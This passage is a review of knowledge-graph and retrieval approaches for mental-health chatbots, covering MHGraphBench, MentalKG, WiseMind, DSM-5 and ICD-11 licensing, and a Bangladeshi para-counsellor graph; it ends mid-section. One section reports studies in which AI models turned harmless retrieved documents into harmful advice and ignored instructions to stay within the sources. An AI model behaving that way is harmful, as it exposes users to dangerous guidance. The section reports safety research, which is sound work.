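In *MHGraphBench*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) turned the psychiatric part of PrimeKG into a multiple-choice quiz for language models. They picked 42 disease nodes by hand, from schizophrenia to social phobia, and kept seven types of links to those nodes. This gave 4,621 triples among 1,847 nodes. About 77% link a disease to a gene or protein, and 844 link a drug to a disease. The graph has no coping steps or rules for talking to a person in crisis. A chatbot could use it to check a claim about a drug, but it would be useless for most of an emotional-support conversation.

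The team gave the quiz to 15 models. The best ones identified a node's type (such as drug, gene or disease) 98% of the time. They did much worse at identifying how a drug relates to a disease. With four options (indication, contraindication, off-label use or none), the best score was 58.6%, from GPT-5.2-chat.

Two harder tasks required the models to combine links. Suppose the graph links a drug to one disease and that disease to a related one. In the yes-or-no task, the model had to say whether the graph also links the drug to the related disease. In the selection task, it had to pick the right label for the relation between them. The team ran both tasks with and without short snippets of text from PrimeKG:

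| Model | Yes-or-no: without | with snippets | Selection: without | with snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.6% | 71.4% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 68.8% | 54.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50.2% | 61.1% | 65.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.1-chat | 50.2% | 60.0% | 60.8% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.5% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 50.1% |

Snippets raised GPT-4.1's score from 57.6% to 71.4% on the yes-or-no task and lowered it from 64.0% to 61.5% on the selection task. Each task had 1,200 questions, so the gain is far too large to be due to chance, but the loss is only 30 questions and could be. Qwen's loss of nearly nine points on the selection task is too large for chance to explain. Of the 15 models, four scored lower with snippets on the yes-or-no task and six did on the selection task.

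Some of the gains are probably less impressive than they look. Without snippets, GPT-5.1-chat and GPT-5.2-chat had identical scores of almost exactly 50% on the yes-or-no task. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so both models may have given the same answer nearly every time. The snippets may have prompted them to consider both answers, which would be an improvement but not necessarily a gain in knowledge.

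The snippets were descriptions of the drug and the two diseases, such as what the drug does in the body or what symptoms the disease causes, rather than triples. The team cut each field off at 220 characters, and it blanked out words like "contraindication" so that the text wouldn't reveal the answer. This is a fair way to test whether background information helps a model reason, but a support chatbot with access to the graph would look up the link itself. MHGraphBench doesn't show how well models use a triple that directly answers the question.

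### Mistaking a warning for a treatment

On average, the 15 models correctly answered 59.1% of questions involving indications and 35.8% of those involving contraindications. GPT-4.1, the best model on contraindications, answered only 43.6% correctly.

Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 83.9% of the questions about indications and 30.3% of those about contraindications. GPT-4o scored 81.9% and 41.8%. This pattern suggests that when a model recognizes a link between a drug and a disorder, it may assume that the drug treats the disorder. In a support chatbot, that mistake is more dangerous than the reverse. Because the models often got contraindications wrong and the graph stores 556 of them, the results also favor looking up the link.

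But these scores measure agreement with PrimeKG, which can be wrong or out of date. Liu and colleagues had no experts check the questions. They also counted a link as absent if it was missing from their part of the graph, but it may be missing only because no source database had recorded it. Some answers marked as errors may therefore be correct. Stronger models are also now available and may do better.

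### How correct material can make a reply worse

One cause is poor matching. A program that always retrieves three passages will do so even if none of them fits, and the model may then treat them as relevant. For example, a message about a frightening boss could bring up a passage on trauma, and the reply could assume that the user has experienced trauma. This may be how constant retrieval produced two replies with unsupported assumptions.

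Better search reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Cheng and colleagues built a counseling chatbot that searches psychology texts through a graph, and they report that the top passage was a good match for about 78% of their test queries. At that rate, a chatbot that always retrieves would still start with a poor match more than one time in five.

A graph can make this worse or better, depending on the question. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) compares graph search with ordinary retrieval (RAG means giving a model retrieved text). Ordinary retrieval did better on simple questions about single facts, because the graph methods also brought in related but unneeded material. Graph methods did better when the answer required connecting facts from different places. A leaflet is probably enough to answer how long a panic attack lasts. The message about the layoff is a better case for a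 graph, because the program has to follow more than one link.

Another cause is that the search may return a true fact but miss others that matter. Antidepressants treat depression, but they can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. A graph can correctly include both facts, but if a user with bipolar disorder mentions only feeling depressed, the search may return only the first. The reply will then be grounded in expert knowledge but still dangerous for that user.

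Retrieved text can also change how the model behaves. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* describes two ways models produced harmful answers from harmless documents. Sometimes they repurposed the information, for example by turning a document about how police use GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. At other times they added harmful details from their own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that the models' safety training didn't cover being asked to summarize sources. Even one document changed the models' behavior, and more documents tended to make it worse.

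This explanation fits the results on the therapy questions. A model that has read three passages on coping techniques may respond as if it were teaching them. But the explanation is untested for emotional support, and it doesn't hold for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers only 0.7% of the time with safe documents and 0.3% without any.

Longer input alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave five models harmful questions together with random documents on safe topics, and all five were safer than with any other kind of document or with none. The worst results came from documents that contained the answer. Given a Wikipedia article of this kind, Gemma 3 12B accurately answered 74.9% of the harmful questions, compared with 25.7% without a document.

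Those articles were a problem because they were accurate. A mental-health knowledge store can have the same weakness. If it lists dangerous overdoses so that the chatbot can recognize an emergency, a person who wants to die could get the list from the chatbot. An expert checking only for accuracy would approve every entry. Each fact also needs a review of whether the chatbot should ever repeat it to a user or only use it internally.

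### From single answers to conversations

None of these three experiments compares a graph with the same knowledge in plain text, or professionally selected material with material selected by laypeople. Hasan, SP and colleagues (2026) came closer to the first comparison in *Enhancing Mental Health Counseling Support in Bangladesh using Culturally-Grounded Knowledge*, where human raters preferred graph-grounded replies to document-grounded ones with all four models.

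All three tests also stop after one answer. *Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* introduces a benchmark with longer counseling dialogues and argues that single-turn tests may overestimate models and hide failures that matter for safety.

Retrieval could work better in a conversation than these tests suggest. People often reveal a problem gradually, so the chatbot has more to search with by the fifth message. It can also ask questions before it searches. If it brings up sleep advice that doesn't fit, the user can say so, and the next search can account for that. CounselBench would count the same mismatch as a failure because it doesn't allow a second message.

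Retrieval could also work worse in long conversations. Earlier replies usually stay in the text the model reads, so a wrong assumption from a badly matched passage can affect everything that follows. Cheng and colleagues tested searches that had to connect the symptoms people mention first with their deeper causes, and their graph found the complete chain of evidence 74% of the time. If a chatbot searches at every turn, even a small error rate makes a bad match likely over a long conversation. For example, if errors are independent and the rate is 5% per turn, the chance of at least one in 20 turns is about 64%.

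A gate like the one Oh and colleagues built would reduce searches, but it would also need to rate the whole conversation. A user might write about the layoff in one message, giving away a dog in the next, and then feeling calmer. None of these messages clearly shows a need for the safety documents when rated alone, and the last might even seem like good news.

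## MentalKG and WiseMind: turning a diagnostic manual into a graph

Mental-health professionals reviewed MentalKG, unlike the graphs and documents in those three tests. It encodes part of DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of diagnostic criteria for mental disorders. In *MentalBench* (Song, Kang and colleagues, 2026), its makers used it to write 24,750 test cases for language models. The models couldn't consult MentalKG during the tests, so the results show what they get wrong without a graph.

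*WiseMind* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an interviewing chatbot that uses a DSM-5 graph. The chatbot diagnosed simulated patients far more accurately with the graph than with retrieved text. MentalKG and WiseMind are both about diagnosis, which an emotional-support chatbot is supposed to avoid, so only part of this work is useful for support.

### How MentalKG stores a diagnosis

A triple can state that poor sleep is a symptom of depression, but DSM-5 criteria include more than a list of symptoms. A depressive episode requires at least five symptoms over two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest, and together they must cause significant distress or impairment. MentalKG stores these thresholds and durations as attributes, which are values recorded inside a node. A program using the graph has to count symptoms and compare dates as well as follow links.

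| Node type | Number | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Disorder | 23 | requirements such as a minimum duration or a traumatic event |
| Symptom group | 23 | a set of symptoms, such as a depressive episode, and how many a person must have |
| Symptom | 84 | a definition and several forms the symptom can take |
| Differential diagnosis | 87 | a rule for telling one disorder from another |

The node for loss of interest, for example, lists giving up hobbies, withdrawing from friends and not caring about one's successes. The team added these variants to make the test cases less repetitive, but they could also help a chatbot recognize symptoms described in everyday speech.

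The differential-diagnosis nodes are the most original part of the graph. Many disorders share symptoms, and DSM-5 explains in prose how to tell them apart. Each node reduces one explanation to a trigger, a key difference and a decision rule. The node leads in one direction, from the disorder a clinician first suspects to an alternative worth considering.

### Depression or bipolar disorder?

Suppose a person has been depressed for five months and the first suspicion is major depressive disorder. If the person also has manic symptoms, such as racing thoughts or little need for sleep, they trigger the rule for bipolar I disorder. The key difference is whether the person meets the criteria for a manic episode or has a history of mania. If $E$ means that the person meets the criteria now and $H$ means that there is a history, the decision is

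$$\text{bipolar I if } E \lor H, \qquad \text{major depression if } \neg E \land \neg H$$

A yes to either question is enough for a diagnosis of bipolar I, while a diagnosis of depression requires a no to both. If one answer is no and nobody has asked the other question, both diagnoses remain possible, and a program can identify the missing question. A similar node covers bipolar II, which involves hypomania, a milder form of mania.

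The earlier message from the person who lost a job shows why this is hard. Being "up till four most nights" could be insomnia, which is common in depression, or a reduced need for sleep, which is a sign of mania. Asking whether the person feels tired the next day would help tell the two apart.

Read literally, the rule also misses people with bipolar disorder who seek help while they are depressed and have no manic symptoms, as they often do, because it starts only when manic symptoms are present. DSM-5 rules out major depressive disorder for anyone who has ever had a manic episode. The node for major depressive disorder printed in the paper has no such requirement, so a program that followed it could diagnose the disorder without asking about past manic episodes. That mistake would be dangerous if it led to an antidepressant prescription.

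### What the two experts checked

A board-certified psychiatrist and a licensed clinical psychologist checked whether each symptom variant in MentalKG belonged to its symptom, whether the criteria matched DSM-5, and whether the rules for telling disorders apart made clinical sense. They also changed the graph. For instance, they made hopelessness a separate symptom instead of a variant of depressed mood, because persistent depressive disorder has its own criterion for it.

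Song and colleagues describe repeated cycles of review but don't report the number of rounds or how often the two experts agreed. They call the graph "psychiatrist-built", but in their more detailed account, the research team turned DSM-5 prose into rules that the experts then refined or discarded. Either way, the graph is much closer to expert-built than HEAL or GENA.

Two of the printed examples contain what look like copying errors. In one, the rule for telling depression from adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to a stressful event, gives a manic episode as the key difference. The key difference should be whether the person meets the full criteria for a depressive episode, as it is in the same node's decision rule. In the other, "generalized worry" is defined as "Recurring thoughts such as 'I want to die'", the same words that begin the definition of suicidal ideation.

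These mistakes may exist only in the paper. If they are also in the graph, a chatbot could classify a suicidal message as ordinary worry. Keeping facts in small pieces lets a reader spot both errors in seconds, but two professionals and a research team apparently missed them.

The graph is small enough to review a second time. At the ten minutes per node assumed for C-Mind, rechecking its 217 nodes would take about 36 hours, plus time for the 332 links.

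### What the 24,750 cases found

The cases are less varied than their number suggests, because they come from 1,650 clinical outlines, each combined with five patient profiles and written up by three language models. The two experts reviewed the outlines and then rated a sample of 220 finished cases.

Each case has four possible diagnoses, and there are four kinds of case. Chart-style cases are organized summaries with everything needed for a diagnosis. Patient narratives are in the first person and omit some of that information. Ambiguous cases fit two disorders and omit the fact that would separate them, so a model has to name both. Resolved cases include that fact, so only one disorder is right. For ambiguous and resolved cases, models were told to choose one or more answers and scored only if they chose exactly the right set.

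| Model | Chart-style | Patient narrative | Ambiguous | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3% | 91.2% | 15.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4% | 90.4% | 22.5% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% | 88.2% | 35.2% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 80.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 89.7% | 77.8% | 55.4% | 2.5% |

The strongest of these were leading models in late 2025. Newer ones have since replaced them and may do better.

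Most models scored around 90% or higher on the chart-style cases, so they had learned the criteria. When the cases were in patients' own words, large models' scores fell by only 3.7 points on average, while scores for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters fell by 10.6.

The last two columns reflect the models' habits more than their knowledge. A model that always named both competing disorders would get every ambiguous case right and every resolved case wrong. Qwen 3 8B leans toward naming both, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually commits to one. When the team told models to give only one answer to the resolved cases, every model they tested did well. The models could apply the rule, but they were bad at judging whether they had enough information to use it.

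The design of the test also partly explains the 15.0%. A patient can't have both major depression and bipolar I as diagnoses, so choosing both can only mean that the model can't tell yet. A clinician who couldn't tell would probably note a provisional diagnosis and ask about past mania. In the test, a model can't ask questions and is marked wrong if it names only the likelier disorder. The experts were also less sure of these cases, rating their diagnostic validity at 4.20 and 4.02 out of 5, the lowest of the four kinds.

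The answer key is also less strict than DSM-5 in places. To imitate how patients talk, the team left symptoms out of every case except the chart-style ones. The printed outline of a resolved case of major depression lists four symptoms, but the graph requires five, so a model that applied DSM-5 strictly would have had reason to reject the answer marked correct.

### What can a graph add if the model knows the facts?

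A graph could help these models more by tracking what the chatbot has yet to find out than by supplying the DSM-5 criteria, which would probably help little because the models have already learned them. A program could mark each condition in a rule as yes, no or unknown, and prevent the model from settling on a diagnosis while an important condition was unknown. In an ambiguous case, the chatbot would then ask the patient for the missing information.

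MentalBench can't test this idea fairly because its cases and correct answers both came from MentalKG, so a model with access to the graph would have the source of the answers. A fair test would use cases written by clinicians who had never seen the graph.

A graph can also check a diagnosis after the model has made it. *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads a doctor-patient conversation and lists the symptoms, the criteria they meet, any reasons to exclude the disorder, and a diagnosis. A second stage compares these claims with triples from DSM-5, such as "major depressive disorder, has symptom, depressed mood", and computes a confidence score that combines support in the graph with logical consistency.

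This would catch an invented criterion. But the model also receives the graph in its prompt, so an error in the graph could both mislead the model and let its wrong answer pass the check. A check on the final diagnosis also can't make up for a question that the doctor never asked.

### How WiseMind conducts an interview

WiseMind uses its graph during the conversation. Wu and colleagues converted the decision trees for DSM-5-TR, the revised text of the manual, into a graph. Each node is a decision point that contains a criterion and the logic for applying it, and the links lead to the next decision. A clinician using the tree for depressed mood, for instance, works through the possible causes and the rules for excluding them.

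Two language models share the work. Wu and colleagues call them the "reasonable mind" and the "emotional mind", terms from dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment that teaches people to balance reason and emotion. The first model judges the patient's answer, and the second writes the next question. With $v$ for the current node, $D$ for the conversation so far, $r$ for the latest answer and $G$ for the graph, each turn has four steps:

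$$K = R(v, D, G), \quad a = P(K, r, D), \quad v' = T(v, a, G), \quad q = Q(v', a, D, G)$$

The system retrieves the relevant knowledge $K$, and the first model chooses an action $a$ from four options: the person meets the criterion, doesn't meet it, needs to give more details, or has contradicted an earlier answer. The action and the graph determine the next node $v'$, and the second model writes the question $q$.

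In an invented example, the current node asks about past mania, and the person answers, "There was a time last year when I hardly slept and felt amazing." The first model selects "more details" because the person hasn't said how long this lasted. The second model then generates the question, "That sounds like quite a change. Do you remember how long it went on?" If the person says it lasted two weeks and ended with them losing their savings, the first model can mark the criterion as met, and the graph leads toward bipolar disorder.

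C-Mind also prescribes the next step, but WiseMind's path depends on a language model's judgment of every answer. If the model rules out a criterion too quickly, the interview follows the wrong branch of the graph. The action for requesting details is therefore important. Accuracy was 55.5% without it, compared with 85.6% for the best complete version.

### What WiseMind's tests found

The main test used 192 simulated patients, three for each of 64 diagnoses related to depression, bipolar disorder and anxiety. Language models wrote and played the patients. The team collected 1,206 conversations and measured how often the final diagnosis was right and what share of the essential decision points the interview covered.

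| System | Correct diagnosis | Decision points covered |
|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary prompt | 31.6% | not reported |
| One model, example cases in the prompt | 35.6% | 56.8% |
| One model, retrieved text | 37.7% | 42.2% |
| One model, graph | 70.7% | 88.8% |
| WiseMind with text instead of the graph | 38.6% | 41.6% |
| WiseMind, same model in both roles | 80.2% | 87.5% |
| WiseMind, different models in the two roles | 85.6% | 95.6% |

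The graph helped most by far, raising accuracy by 39 points over an ordinary prompt, while retrieved text raised it by about six. Adding a second model without the graph made almost no difference. This is one of the few experiments to compare a graph with text, and a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the simulated patients give the graph an advantage. The team generated most of them from the same DSM-5-TR decision trees that WiseMind follows, giving each patient a list of the criteria they met and didn't meet along one path. Real people's symptoms aren't generated from a path in a manual, and their answers are rarely so consistent. Covering the decision points is an even easier test for WiseMind, because its graph contains them. A more demanding comparison would have given the single model the complete decision tree as plain text, to separate the value of the tree from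 that of the graph.

The headline score also seems to come from far fewer than 1,206 conversations. It is the average of 87.5% for depression, 93.3% for bipolar disorder and 76.0% for anxiety. These equal 21 of 24, 14 of 15 and 19 of 25, and the graph has exactly 24, 15 and 25 diagnoses for the three conditions, which suggests one conversation per diagnosis, or 64 in all. By the same count, WiseMind got 54 right with different models in its two roles and 52 with the same model in both. A difference of two conversations is too small to justify the paper's advice to mix models, at least for accuracy.

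Wu and colleagues compare the 85.6% with 86.0% for human clinicians, but the clinician figure comes from other research, not from clinicians interviewing the same patients. The tests used models available in February 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A current model might do much better with an ordinary prompt, which would shrink the graph's advantage.

In 180 further sessions, which the paper calls real interactions, six people with computing backgrounds played patients in their own words and rated the chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the single model's empathy at 0.42 with an ordinary prompt and 0.51 with the graph. They rated WiseMind's at 0.68 with text instead of the graph and 0.82 in its best version. Having a separate model write the questions therefore improved empathy more than the graph did, but the graph improved accuracy more. Three mental-health professionals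 also preferred the full system to the ordinary prompt, rating its precision at 0.77 compared with 0.47.

### Where WiseMind went wrong

The team tested how WiseMind handled errors and difficult users in 30 simulated cases. It corrected itself and reached a safe or correct result in 24 of them. In 11 cases, including some of those 24, it alerted a human or stopped.

| Problem (5 cases each) | Resolved | Escalated |
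|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision by the reasoning model | 3 | 1 |
| Faulty question from the empathic model | 4 | 2 |
| Suicidal or homicidal talk | 5 | 5 |
| Contradictory answers | 4 | 1 |
| Very short answers | 3 | 0 |
| Very long answers | 5 | 2 |

The failures with very short answers are the most worrying. In two of the five cases, WiseMind neither recovered nor alerted anyone. People who are ashamed, exhausted or suspicious often say little, and a chatbot can't get far through a graph if every answer is "I guess".

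WiseMind caught all five cases of suicidal or homicidal talk, but five are too few to show that it would rarely miss one. The team also switched off risk detection during the diagnostic tests, so those tests don't show how often it would interrupt a normal interview. The paper's summary states that the graph greatly reduced hallucinations, but the main text gives no hallucination rate.

Speed is another problem for a chatbot. The reasoning model took about 30 seconds per turn and the empathic model about 20, so if they ran one after the other, a person would wait about 50 seconds for each question. Newer models may be faster.

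Four of the authors work for and own shares in a company developing a commercial version. They keep the code private, whereas Song and colleagues have publicly released MentalKG and its test cases.

### When nobody wants a diagnosis

The American Psychiatric Association says on its *About DSM* page that the manual's criteria are for trained professionals and "not meant to be used by the general public". Benson and colleagues found that chatbots already tend to suggest diagnoses. A graph whose paths end in disorders could make this worse.

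Neither graph is much use once the questions are over. MentalKG contains no coping steps, and WiseMind's interview ends with a diagnosis. The person who lost a job may not meet the criteria for any disorder and still be lonely, short of sleep and worried about rent. Support chatbots routinely talk with people in this situation, but a diagnostic graph has no further guidance for them.

The order of questions would also need to change. WiseMind asks whatever the next decision requires, which suits a booked intake appointment. But in the support conversations that Deng and colleagues analyzed, taking the lead early failed to calm people. Someone who had just been laid off would find it bizarre if a chatbot responded by working through the criteria for mania, even if it phrased the questions kindly.

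Most seriously, a diagnosis is a poor measure of danger. MentalKG distinguishes between wishing not to wake up, wanting to die, having a sudden urge, making a specific plan and attempting suicide. A support chatbot could use these distinctions, but all five count as the same symptom when diagnosing a depressive episode. Someone with a suicide plan and two other symptoms falls short of the threshold, while someone with five symptoms and no thoughts of death reaches it. A chatbot that treated the lack of a diagnosis as a sign of safety would fail the first person, so the crisis rules have to work independently of the diagnostic ones.

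A diagnostic graph could still be useful in the background. If a person mentions weeks of little sleep and wild spending, the graph could prompt the chatbot to ask how long this lasted and then suggest seeing a doctor soon, without naming a disorder. Nobody has tested this. Song and colleagues rule out any patient-facing use of MentalBench, and Wu and colleagues intend WiseMind to assist clinicians under human supervision.

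### Who may reuse the manuals?

A team building such a graph also needs written permission from the American Psychiatric Association, which its *Permissions, Licensing, and Reprints* page requires for any use of DSM-5, commercial or not. Reproduced material must match the original exactly apart from style and format, and the association grants permission to reproduce at most half of the diagnostic criteria. It considers licenses for software that adds its own information, but it does not grant permission for mobile apps or self-diagnosis tools. The page names DSM-5 rather than DSM-5-TR, but the association's request form applies the same limits to the DSM in general.

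The American Psychiatric Association's *Terms of Use* go further, requiring anyone who accepts them to get written permission before putting the association's publications into generative AI or any other machine-learning tool, or its content into an information retrieval system. Together, these terms rule out the most obvious design for a support chatbot, a phone app that retrieves passages from the manual.

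Song and colleagues paraphrased the diagnostic logic instead of copying the text. This may well be lawful, because copyright generally protects the wording of a work and not the facts or ideas in it. But the terms also forbid derivative works, and it is unclear whether a paraphrased rule counts as one, so a company would want legal advice.

ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, is much easier to reuse. WHO's *Terms of Use and License Agreement* puts it under a Creative Commons license that covers diagnostic criteria and guidelines as well as codes, and WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that there are no user fees. The main differences are these:

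| | DSM-5 | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | written permission for every use | open license |
| Use in software | by individual license; no mobile apps or self-diagnosis tools | allowed if the codes, web identifiers and attribution stay in place |
| Changes | reproduced text must match exactly | no adaptations, but developers may add their own fields if they label them |
| Generative AI | only with written permission | the license does not mention it |

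The permission to add fields suits a knowledge graph, because a team could attach its own coping steps and safety rules to ICD-11's entry for an anxiety disorder, as long as it marked them as not coming from WHO. Translating the entries, or mapping them to another classification such as the DSM, requires a separate written agreement. The translation requirement is an obstacle for a team whose users speak a language without an official translation. It's unclear whether a model that rewords an entry for a distressed user is making an adaptation.

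WHO provides the ICD-API, which lets a program search ICD-11 over the internet and retrieve matching entries. The entries already have web identifiers and recorded relationships, so a developer gets nodes and links without having to extract them from prose. A reviewer can use the identifiers to trace each fact to the official entry. WHO also offers a version that runs on local computers, so a chatbot could search ICD-11 without sending anything about a user's mental health to an outside server.

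The interface was handling four million requests a day by May 2026, but it serves work such as coding death certificates, so its heavy use is not evidence that it improves a chatbot's replies. It can return the entry for a depressive episode, but another program has to decide whether a user saying "What's the point" is a reason to look it up.

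## A hand-built graph for para-counsellors in Bangladesh

ICD-11, a classification of diseases, is free to reuse but doesn't contain the words a housemaid in Bangladesh might use for her distress, or the steps a counselor with a month's training could take to help her. Hasan and colleagues built a graph of this kind of knowledge by hand with psychologists, psychiatrists and people who have lived with mental-health problems. Of the graphs described so far, it comes closest to an expert-built graph for support rather than diagnosis. Raters preferred replies drafted with it to those drafted from case documents, but the comparison leaves too much unresolved to show that the graph format was the reason.

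### Counseling with very few specialists

Bangladesh's health minister told parliament in July 2026 that the country had 1.17 mental-health professionals per 100,000 people and that more than 92% of people with mental-health conditions got no treatment, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Health Minister* (2026). The worldwide median for professionals is about eleven times as high. The 1.17 figure is at least four years old, since The Business Standard's *Mental health issues surge after Covid but treatment meagre* quotes it from the 2022 national policy.

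Para-counselors, who are non-specialists trained in basic counseling and mental health first aid, fill part of the gap. Their training typically takes a few weeks to a month, though Shojon, a Bangladeshi counseling service, runs a six-month diploma, according to The Daily Star's *Shojon offering affordable psychological counselling*. Community health workers refer people in distress to a para-counselor, who holds about four to six sessions with each person and refers anyone who needs a psychologist or psychiatrist. The development organization BRAC has 444 trained para-counselors and reports reaching 252,523 people, or roughly 570 per para-counselor.

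Para-counsellors often work with little supervision and have nobody to ask when a case puzzles them. Hasan and colleagues want to give para-counsellors, rather than clients, a program that drafts a response from session notes and answers questions about counselling strategies.

### From 402 records to 69 cases

The data came from Sajida Foundation, a Bangladeshi nonprofit whose para-counsellors had written records in Bangla on 402 clients. Each record gives the client's age, work, marital status and reported causes of distress, along with notes on two to six sessions.

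Six annotators reviewed the records in two stages. In the first, a person with lived experience of mental-health problems and two public-health researchers removed names, addresses, workplaces and community names. They replaced dates with phrases like "7 days after the first session". They also checked that the notes followed a coherent sequence from a cause to its effect on the client, the para-counselor's response and the outcome.

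In the second stage, two licensed psychologists split the cases evenly and judged whether each story made clinical sense and whether the intervention suited the client. They also had to flag any point that called for an emergency step, such as a crisis referral or hospitalization. When one had doubts about a case, the two discussed it with a psychiatrist and reached a final decision.

This saves psychiatrists' time in a country that has very few of them. But if each psychologist read only half of the cases, no one else with clinical training checked the cases that psychologist found unproblematic. The paper doesn't report a rate of agreement.

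Only 69 cases (17%) were kept. Hasan and colleagues don't break down the 333 exclusions by reason, but the requirement for a complete story probably explains many of them, because hurried notes often leave out how things ended. A client who stops coming after the second session also leaves no outcome to record, so the graph probably contains more about counseling that seemed to work than about counseling that failed.

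The 69 people are also a narrow group. All but four were women, and at least 51 were married. The largest groups were people out of work (32) and housemaids (15). Forty could at most sign their names. A graph drawn from their lives may be of little use to a male student or a retired teacher in the same city.

The team then held a co-design workshop. In co-design, the people who will use a tool or be affected by it help decide what goes into it. Para-counselors, people with lived experience, psychologists and psychiatrists helped choose the nodes and links. The mix makes sense, because a psychiatrist may know which symptom is dangerous while a para-counselor knows whether a client's family will let her leave the house for a weekly meeting. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, how long they spent, or how they settled disagreements.

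### A path from debt to support

The graph has 308 nodes for causes, effects, interventions, outcomes and categories. Nine types of link connect them:

| Link | What it connects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| mitigates | an intervention to an effect | 368 |
| leads to | an intervention to an outcome | 184 |
| causes | a cause to an effect | 92 |
| addresses | an intervention to a cause | 92 |
| belongs to | a node to its category | 23 |
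| complements | an intervention to another | 20 |
| related to | any two nodes | 20 |
| exacerbates | a cause to another cause | 14 |
| requires | an intervention to another | 9 |

The paper gives the total as 642 links, but the rows of its table add up to 822. Leaving out rows doesn't produce 642 either. The team may have merged 180 duplicates when it moved the graph into a database, or one of the figures may be out of date.

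The four largest counts are also all multiples of 92 (92, 92, 184 and 368). This looks like a template that gave every pair of cause and effect one link for addressing the cause, two for outcomes and four for easing the effect. If so, the experts may have approved the pattern without weighing every link.

The four main types are easiest to follow in an example. These nodes are illustrative, but the links obey the rules in the table:

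| Node | Link | Node |
|---|---|---|
| unpaid loan | causes | constant worry |
| counseling | mitigates | constant worry |
| counseling | leads to | better sleep |
| agreeing on smaller installments | addresses | unpaid loan |

Suppose a para-counselor's notes describe a woman who owes money to a lender. The program starts at the loan node and follows a "causes" link to worry. It then looks for interventions that link to either node, and finds counseling for the worry and smaller installments for the loan. "Leads to" links connect these interventions to the outcomes the para-counselor can hope for.

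Separating "addresses" from "mitigates" is a good idea, because counseling may help a person sleep but won't pay off a loan. The graph has four times as many "mitigates" links as "addresses" links. This may just come from the template, but it also fits para-counselors, who with a month's training can do more about worry than about debt.

The label "causes" is stronger than the evidence supports. A para-counselor noted that a client had money troubles and slept badly, and professionals found the connection plausible. The evidence for "leads to" is weaker still, because a client who felt better after four sessions might have felt better anyway, and the records include no comparison group of people who had no counseling. The links are useful as informed judgments about individual cases, but nobody measured the effects.

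### The graph against the case documents

Hasan and colleagues compared two ways of giving a language model this knowledge. In the document condition, a program retrieved from the annotated cases up to three passages closest in meaning to the query, each at most 500 words long. In the graph condition, the program retrieved up to five interventions, ten chains of causes related to poverty, and eight interventions that the team calls generally effective.

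They first ran 17 models with documents only and scored the replies by their similarity to a reference counseling guide. BERTScore compares two texts token by token, using vectors that represent each token's meaning in context. SBERT compares the texts as wholes, with one vector for each. BERTScore hardly separated the models, with a range of 84.95 to 86.84. SBERT ranged from 69.31 to 86.22. The team chose four models to test with the graph and had people rate their replies from 1 (best) to 5 (worst):

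| Model | BERTScore: documents | graph | SBERT: documents | graph | Human rating: documents | graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.84 | 87.38 | 83.47 | 82.95 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.39 | 87.18 | 83.09 | 83.28 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.57 | 86.37 | 86.22 | 82.79 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.39 | 86.02 | 82.64 | 78.40 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

With the graph, BERTScore rose for all four models, by 0.54 to 0.80 points. These gains are sizeable given that the best and worst of the 17 models were only 1.89 points apart. SBERT fell for three of the four, so the two measures give conflicting evidence on whether the graph brought the replies closer to the reference. The human ratings therefore matter most.

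Those ratings improved for every model, by 0.4 to 0.9 points. They are averages over five qualities. Averaged across the four models, the changes were as follows:

| Quality | Documents | Graph | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the problem | 2.88 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| Wording and tone | 2.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Choice of intervention | 2.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Practical guidance | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
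| Attention to family, money and surroundings | 2.63 | 2.25 | 0.38 |

The graph helped most with analyzing the problem, as one would expect from a graph of causes. More surprisingly, replies improved least in their attention to poverty and family life (the last row), even though the graph is about these subjects. The gain in wording is also strange, because a link such as "counseling mitigates stress" contains no guidance on tone. Perhaps the models wrote more plainly from short facts than from long case notes, or perhaps the raters liked the graph replies in general and scored them higher on everything.

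### How many people rated how many replies?

The paper's raters included two public-health researchers and an unspecified number of psychologists, psychiatrists and people with lived experience. The introduction also lists para-counsellors as raters, but the description of the evaluation omits them, so it's unclear whether the intended users judged the tool at all. The paper doesn't report the number of replies or any measure of agreement between the raters.

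Each score may be the average of only two ratings. All 40 category scores end in .0 or .5, as averages of two ratings always do, and averages of many ratings would almost never show that pattern. The team may instead have rounded to the nearest half. If each score does rest on two ratings, an improvement of 0.5 means that one person rated one reply one point higher.

The graph improved scores for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and quality and left the other two unchanged. But these are not 20 independent tests, because the same people probably scored all five qualities of a reply at once. The paper also doesn't say whether raters knew which replies came from the graph, or whether they had helped to build it. Raters who had chosen the links in a workshop could easily recognize them in a reply and approve of the reply for that reason.

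### What differed besides the format

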